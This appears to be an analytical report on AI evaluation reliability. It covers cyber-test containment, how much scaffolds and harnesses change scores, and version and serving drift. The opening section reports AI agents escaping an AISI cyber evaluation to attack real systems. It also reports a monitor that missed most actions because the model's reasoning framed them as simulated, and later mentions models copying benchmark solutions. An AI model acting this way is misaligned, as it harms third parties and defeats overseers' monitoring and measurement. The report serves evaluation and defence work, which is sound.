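Actions outside AISI's test began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July. That day, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI says that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

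Ordinary security alarms are of little use in a cyber evaluation, because the model is supposed to attack something. Irregular found that most existing tools also flag the legitimate attacks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which screen the public versions of its models, would have blocked the incidents near the start of each run, because the instructions described an attack. They would have stopped a properly contained exercise just as early.

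An alarm based on where the model connects avoids this problem. A sealed test should have no connections to the public internet, so a single one can stop the run automatically, without anyone having to decide whether the model's behaviour is suspicious.

If the test allows internet access, a person or an automated monitor has to judge what the model does with it. Anthropic tried one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

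Monitors can still benefit from seeing the reasoning. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model's break-in only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. It would be sensible to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either run raises an alarm.

Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they work than catching a new incident would be.

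### How much internet access a test needs

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. Real attackers use the internet, and a model that can't look anything up may fail at a task it would complete for a criminal with internet access. If c_test has no internet access and c_live does, Δ is likely to be positive, and the evaluator will underestimate the danger. AISI gave its agents access for much the same reason and says this was common practice.

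The argument against this is that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. A company that has never heard of the test may lose its data so that a developer can get a more accurate score. AISI admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

The choice is not simply between open access and none:

| Access | What the test loses | What can still go wrong |
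|---|---|---|
| None | Anything that the model would have looked up or downloaded | The model finds an open path or breaks the isolation |
| Local copies of selected tools and websites | Anything that nobody thought to copy | The same |
| A short list of approved outside sites | Access to the rest of the internet | The model misuses a site on the list |
| Open access with live monitoring | Very little | The model does harm before anyone stops it |

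AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and local copies could have met much of that need. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because the agents did much of their damage on GitHub, where programmers both download and publish code. The list would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block anything the agents tried to post there.

Evaluators could measure what they lose by sealing a test by running the same tasks without outside material and with local copies of it, then comparing the scores. If the copies make no difference, open access is less likely to add much. If they raise scores a lot, the evaluator has a reason to copy more material before considering a live connection.

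More realistic simulations are also riskier if the barrier fails, because a model that reaches the real internet will find it harder to recognise. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. A realistic test therefore needs stronger containment than a crude one, even if neither is supposed to be online.

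AISI announced tighter controls in August. It said it would require a justification each time for internet access, and that it was building detailed network controls into its cyber tests, as its other evaluations already had. It also promised live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A few days earlier, it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models, so AISI may not be able to rely on newer models behaving better.

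Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and resumed them by the end of August with new safeguards. Its contractors must now meet set requirements before running an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. OpenAI is also building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access.

Outside scrutiny has been slower for Anthropic than for OpenAI. In August, METR (an independent organisation that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research published a review of the OpenAI incident. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it does not appear to have published a report by October 2026. Irregular has promised a white paper on internet access and other practices in cyber evaluations, but this does not seem to have been published either.

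## How much the evaluation harness changes an AI system's score

Sealing a test off from the internet is one of many choices that can change an AI system's score. Others include the prompt, the tools, how the scaffold handles earlier steps, the time limit, the machines and the scoring rule. With the same model and tasks, researchers have measured effects ranging from none detectable to 80 percentage points.

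Many of these measurements come from programming benchmarks, because a computer can check the answers. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix real problems in public software projects, and tests then check the result. SWE-bench has several versions, including SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In Terminal-Bench, an agent works on tasks by typing commands.

### Prompts and tools

A single sentence in the prompt can decide whether an answer passes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research organisation runs that benchmark, explains why the prompt includes an instruction not to change a project's tests. Without it, a model might sensibly rename a function and fail because the original tests still use the old name. A programmer who asks an agent for the same fix may not mention the tests, and may get working code that the benchmark would have failed.

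Tools can have a larger effect. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, compared two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. Terminus-2 gives a model only a command line, while Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these scores, from which the last column follows:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
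| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13.1 points with the bare command line but by only 2.6 in Codex CLI, so a buyer could reach opposite conclusions about whether it is worth a higher price, depending on which column they read. The two scaffolds have different prompts as well as different tools, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

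Adding tools doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosing the scaffold behind every score, cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

### Memory between steps

The largest measured effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to play without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human.

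OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the transcript once the transcript grew beyond 175,000 characters.

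OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletion of old text with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens, the short pieces of text that providers charge for. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so if its description is accurate, the official harness had been understating the performance that OpenAI's users get.

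ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested a newer model with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
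| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for a difference of 35.9 points. Effort level greatly affects scores under Standard but hardly affects them under Provider Adapter, where every score is close to the ceiling, so an evaluator's conclusion about effort would depend on the harness. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

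The results summary in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92.1 points. Under the Standard harness, the newer model gained 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points came from the change of harness and effort level.

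### Work that the scaffold does for the model

A scaffold can retry failed requests, correct badly formed ones and tidy the answer before submitting it. If it does enough of this, the score no longer depends much on the model.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, give an extreme case from ComtradeBench, which asks an agent to collect trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails, repeats records or mixes in totals. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed the repeats and totals, and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

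The researchers then made the models do this work themselves on one task. Seven models had submitted identical data through the old scaffold. Without its help, four of them still got every record right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.

For a company that sells the complete system, building a scaffold that does the difficult part is good engineering. But a buyer who plans to use the model in a different scaffold learns almost nothing from scores measured with the company's scaffold.

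### Time limits and computing resources

A model that would eventually solve a task fails if it first reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can produce, so its score depends partly on those limits. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, raising the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the result, which suggests that the original limit was high enough.

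Memory and processing power also affect scores, because a programming agent installs and runs software during the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. At the strictest level, the system shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly. The least strict level had no limit.

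The score was 6 points higher without a limit, but there seem to be two separate effects:

- Up to three times the recommended resources, technical errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score didn't detectably change. Most of the agents that the system had shut down were going to fail anyway.
- Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. The agents could now use methods that needed more memory.

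In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory before these models have written any of their solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that use little memory, and a loose one favours models that use whatever is available. Neither limit is wrong, but a company whose agents run on small machines should test them on machines of that size.

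The effect is smaller on tasks that need little memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because heavy use slows the model's responses, but it did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless both models were tested with the same documented configuration. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

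### Scoring

Faults in the scoring can lower everyone's results. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that were too specific and checks that were too loose. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The old scores therefore ranked the agents reasonably well but understated how many tasks they could do.

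Other scoring rules give high scores to wrong answers. ComtradeBench's original rule checked the format of the answer and the agent's own description of its work. It gave 0.987 to both the correct records and a set of invented ones.

Scoring rules can also penalise one scaffold more than another. When METR tried two commercial scaffolds, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own, and then corrected the scores.

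### Four scores for one model on SWE-bench Pro

In a frequently cited example of a scaffold effect, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a company that makes a search tool for coding agents. By comparison, the top six models on that leaderboard were only 4.9 points apart under the standard scaffold.

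At least two more scores exist for the same model:

| Source of the score | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard leaderboard | SWE-Agent | 45.9% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Anthropic, as quoted by CAIS | Not given by CAIS | 51.6% |
| Claude Code entry | Claude Code | 55.4% |

Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that released the benchmark, says it used SWE-Agent as the scaffold for its own runs. A chart of the results by the software company Quesma (2026) marks the Claude Code score as self-reported.

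More than half of the 9.5-point gap is between SWE-Agent and Terminus-2, two general scaffolds that anyone can use. Claude Code scores only 4.0 points higher than Terminus-2, which has no special tools. Different organisations ran these tests on different machines, so even those 4.0 points may not come from the scaffold.

CAIS found that agents with a command line could also cheat by looking up the real fix in the project's history or downloading it from the internet, so it hid the history and blocked the main download sites before its own runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions this way.

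In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, or roughly 220 of the 731 public ones. The broken tasks could hide part of the scaffold effect or create part of it. If both scaffolds fail every broken task, the whole difference comes from the other 70%, and the gap on sound tasks is 9.5 / 0.7, or about 13.6 points. If Claude Code is better at guessing what a badly written test checks for, the gap on sound tasks could be smaller than 9.5 points. The only way to tell is to score the sound tasks separately.

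The example is good evidence that published scores for one model can differ by almost ten points, but weaker evidence that the scaffold caused the whole difference.

### Telling a scaffold effect from chance

Even a test with identical settings can give a different score the second time. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues provide a small example with tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. They tried three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, on the same 15 shop-related tasks. This table gives the number of tasks each model solved:

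| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o solved ten of the 15 tasks with the tool-calling scaffold and six with ReAct, a difference of 0.267, the largest in the table. But when the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That difference of 0.133 is half as large as the largest scaffold effect.

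GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with ReAct. If the scaffold made no difference, each of these eight tasks would be equally likely to favor either one. A sign test shows that a split of 6 to 2 or wider would then occur about 29% of the time, so chance could easily explain the result.

The difference is also the largest of 18, since each of three models has six possible pairs of scaffolds. The largest of many differences tends to be big even if all of them are due to chance.

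ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models in the table, which is a better hint that scaffolds affect scores, though far from proof. If scaffolds made no difference, the three models would share the same worst scaffold only about once in 16 times.

More tasks would help most. If the results had changed in the same proportions on 150 tasks, with 60 in favour of tool-calling and 20 in favour of ReAct, a split that wide would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Repeating the same 15 tasks many times would average out random variation between runs, but those tasks might still be a poor sample of what customers ask for.

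Larger benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, which makes a model's word choice as predictable as possible. The analysis *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that for 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs of agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the difference in score was too small to distinguish from noise.

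### Studies that find little difference

METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would lengthen models' time horizons, its main measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the best one.

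METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. To judge the role of chance, METR redrew its set of tasks at random many times and recalculated the results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

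METR thinks this is unsurprising because people mostly use these products interactively. In the tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after finding that the plan was poor. The result is also somewhat imprecise. METR says small changes to its versions of the products might have helped them moderately, and that a GPT-5 model made for Codex might have done better, although it doubts that the time horizon would have more than doubled. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both date from 2025.

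*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus solved | MiniMax M2.5 solved | Tokens per solved task (Qwen) | Tokens per solved task (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
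| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For each model, the scaffolds' scores differ by 0 to 8 points, and most of these differences are well within the margin of error. The largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. But OpenCode uses about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved.

That factor of 40 may be largely due to differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. The figures for Goose with Qwen work out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. This is implausibly low if the count includes all the text the model rereads at every turn, as the OpenCode count appears to. Vats and Golev took each total from the scaffold's own records and acknowledge that accounting differences may contribute, though they consider the ratio robust. For a buyer who cares about cost, the providers'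 bills would be a better comparison.

Scaffolds with similar scores also failed in different ways. When Goose failed, it most often stopped without a solution, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. OpenHands-SDK submitted wrong solutions in 14 of 100 attempts, which Goose and OpenCode never did. Someone who has to check an agent's work might reasonably prefer a scaffold that gives up to one that submits a wrong answer.

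### How both sets of results can be right

The large effects mostly appear when one scaffold lacks something the model needs. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 removes the model's reasoning between moves. The bare scaffold that Zhang and colleagues tested did not retry failed tool calls or condense long transcripts. METR's scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex all give the model a workable loop and the tools to finish the task, so there is less to gain from switching between them.

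The harness's effect also depends on the type of task. Forgetting lowers a model's score on a puzzle that requires hundreds of connected moves, but it may not on a short repair to a program. Scaffolds built for one kind of work can also be bad at another. Zhang and colleagues cite results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent, which is made for programming, and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold.

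An average can hide effects that cancel out. The three scaffolds Vats and Golev tested had similar overall scores, but on tasks that required writing a new program, OpenHands-SDK solved 69% and the other two solved 38% each. With only 16 attempts per scaffold, this difference could be due to chance, but a company that mainly writes new programs would want to know whether it is.

Small studies can also miss real effects. An interval from 0 to 18 points is consistent with both no difference and a very large one. A finding of "no significant difference" on 50 tasks therefore doesn't contradict a 10-point effect found elsewhere.

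A scaffold effect that is small compared with the whole scale can still change which model comes first. Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their similar ability. Changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5.0 points, less than changing the scaffold did, and each model came first in one of the three scaffolds. Those leads ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points, so noise probably decided part of the order. A much weaker model would almost certainly have come last in every scaffold.

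Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. They used about 30,000 attempts from 22 benchmarks. Their "inter-scaffold reliability" treats two scaffolds like two examiners who mark the same students. A value near 1 means that both put the models in much the same order, and a value near 0 means that the order under one is almost no guide to the order under the other. For a very long test it approaches

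ρ = V_model / (V_model + V_fit),

where V_model is the variation that comes from lasting differences between models, and V_fit is the variation that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't lower ρ, because the order stays the same.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. On a very long test, 0.151 would mean that the fit between model and scaffold causes more than five times as much variation as the models' own differences, while 0.852 would mean that it causes less than a fifth as much. How much scaffolds matter depends on the benchmark, so a finding from one may not carry over to another. The estimates are rough, because each of the nine benchmarks that supplied most of the data had only two or three scaffolds.

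### One common scaffold or the product's own

An evaluator publishing a score has to choose between running every model in one common scaffold and running each in the product its developer sells.

The argument for a common scaffold is fairness. If two models get different tools and prompts, nobody can tell whether the better score comes from the model or the scaffold. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness this way, and adds that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games without special help. A common scaffold also stops developers from tuning a product to the benchmark. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the shared prompt behind the SWE-bench leaderboard leaves the quality of each product's own scaffold unmeasured.

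Critics answer that no common scaffold is neutral. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes it tests them under conditions that never occur in use. A rival model trained to write careful notes might lose far fewer points. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings that match ChatGPT and Codex. It has an obvious interest in this, since those settings tripled its score, but ARC Prize's own results confirm that the settings make a very large difference.

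A score measured with the product's own scaffold reflects what customers get, at least if the test uses the same version and settings. But developers change their products often, so the score may soon be out of date. It can also mislead when nobody is there to answer the agent's questions, as METR found with Codex. And some customers buy access to the model and build their own scaffold instead of using the product.

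Each choice is right for a different question:

| Question | What to run |
|---|---|
| Which model does better under the same conditions? | Every model in one common scaffold, and preferably in several |
| What do users of this product get? | The product's own scaffold, with its normal settings |
| Which model should a company put in its own software? | Each candidate in that company's scaffold |

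Figures from Hardy and colleagues support this division. Current benchmarks rank complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. Reliability falls to between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise this by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds. An evaluator with money for 1,000 more attempts should probably spend it on testing a third or fourth scaffold.

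Publishing both kinds of score is best when the budget allows. ARC Prize now does this for its benchmark and labels each result with its harness. Epoch AI adds Claude Code and Codex results to those from its common scaffold, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists scores by pairs of model and agent tool. For safety tests, it also matters how much a model could do in the best scaffold somebody might build for it.

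The travel company can't choose a model from these leaderboards alone, because none of them used its prompt, tools or customers' questions. It can use the common-scaffold scores to pick three or four candidates, and should include a cheap one, since GPT-5.4 nano came within 2.6 points of the full model once it had a good scaffold. It then has to test the candidates in its own booking agent, on many more than 15 requests.

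## Confirming that the released AI system is the one evaluated

Suppose the travel company tests a model in its booking agent and then launches the agent. The test result describes the agent on the day of the test. It may stop applying if the supplier releases a different version of the model, somebody changes the product around the model, or the machines that run the model begin to alter its output. A new version changes m, and the other two change c_live. In each case the company's slides still show the old S(m, c_test), although the score that customers would get has changed.

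### Scores from versions that nobody could use

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In the launch text, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

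Developers could not download the experimental version. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Meta's website described it as "optimised for conversationality". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the model's replies were longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked about 32nd on LMArena, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Votes partly reflect style, so the drop is weak evidence about the model's ability in mathematics or programming, but it does show that the published rating did not apply to the released version.

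Meta had disclosed the difference, but in words that were easy to miss. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena promised to update its leaderboard policies and decided to score only the unmodified Maverick from then on.

OpenAI's o3 model changed between its announcement and its release. ARC Prize tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-3, in December 2024 and the released model in April 2025. The table combines ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

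| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Within the leaderboard's cost limit | 75.7% |
| Preview | 172 times as much computing | 87.5% |
| Released | Low effort | 41% |
| Released | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released | High effort | No reliable score |

At medium effort, the released model failed to return seven of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%. At high effort, the model returned 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize warns against using that figure because the answers that came back first were more often right, so its closeness to the preview's 87.5% is not reliable evidence that little had changed.

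OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the earlier preview, with less compute and extra tuning for chat. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Because these things all changed together, we can't tell from the scores how much each one mattered. ARC Prize put a correction at the top of its December announcement and now calls the earlier model "o3-preview". The correction was worthwhile because people keep citing a record score long after it is announced.

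### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the problems to three changes to the product. Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to a model. A benchmark that used the API would therefore have missed all three.

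| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

**Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium** because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its evaluations had correctly shown slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed. It added notices telling users they could switch back to high, but most kept the default. For 34 days, a score measured at high effort did not describe the system most users had.

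**The caching fault deleted the model's record of why it had acted.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour idle, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Users saw repetition and odd choices of tools. The fault was much like the official ARC-AGI-3 harness's treatment of OpenAI's models, but it was unintended.

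The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an evaluation that runs without a break never triggers it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. One experiment ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

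Anthropic introduced the brevity instruction with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. It limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. One bad result among several could be chance, and detecting a drop this small can take thousands of attempts. But the same drop in two models is more convincing, and removing a sentence has almost no downside.

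The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline. Early on, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and will gradually release any change that might reduce quality, after a waiting period. It is giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the caching fault when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

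### Three faults in the machines that run Claude

A fault in the serving system can change a model's output when both the model and the product are the same as before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults from August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic made it worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
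- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong. A few people who asked a question in English got a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The model sometimes lost the most likely token altogether. Anthropic reversed the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

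Engineers noticed tokens disappearing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper compiler fault it had been hiding. Whether that fault appeared depended on, among other things, whether debugging tools were on.

Evaluations missed these faults partly because an average dilutes them. If a share q of requests reaches faulty servers, the average score falls by

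q × (S_good − S_bad),

where S_good and S_bad are the scores on working and faulty servers. With q at 0.8%, the average can fall by no more than 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request fails. Suppose instead that q is 16% and the faulty servers score 10 points lower. The average then falls by 1.6 points, which is easily lost in the noise. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there with the next one, and would have had the full 10-point loss. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

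Anthropic gives further reasons the faults were hard to detect. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass an evaluation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also released changes to small groups first, but this did not expose the faults. It now has evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

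### One model at different hosts

Many companies, called hosts, sell access to the same open-weight model, and customers often choose between them on price and speed. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) republished the median scores from mid-August and from 20 August, after some hosts had made repairs.

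The last column below comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, as of autumn 2026. It uses different tests and gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the other columns.

| Host | AIME, first run | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Share of reference, 2026 |
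|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's serving software was out of date and ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Anthropic later made the same reduction in Claude Code deliberately, but Azure's was unintentional.

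Amazon had one of the lower scores in 2025 and the highest in 2026, while Together AI moved in the opposite direction. A host's good score last year is therefore weak evidence of how it performs today. Price isn't a reliable guide either, because CoreWeave, the cheapest per task of the 15 hosts in 2026, matched the reference exactly.

The host matters more for some models than for others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found differences between hosts for every open model it tried, and larger problems with a recent model than with established ones. But it counted a request as a wrong answer when a busy host rejected it, so some of these differences reflect the hosts' reliability rather than the quality of their replies.

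### Why the results differ

**Numerical precision.** Computers round the numbers inside a model, and the common BF16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits of each. The next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256 because each result is rounded down, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. The number of chips and of simultaneous requests can change the order of such additions, and so slightly change the probability of each token.

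FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps eleven binary digits, so its steps are eight times finer than BF16's. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the probability of the top token varied about 5 to 11 times as much in BF16 as in FP16, which fits this difference quite well. The variation was still well under one percentage point, so it matters mainly when two tokens are almost tied. Even then, a switch from "the" to "that" need not change the answer. Hosts that compress a model to far fewer digits run a greater risk of changing its answers.

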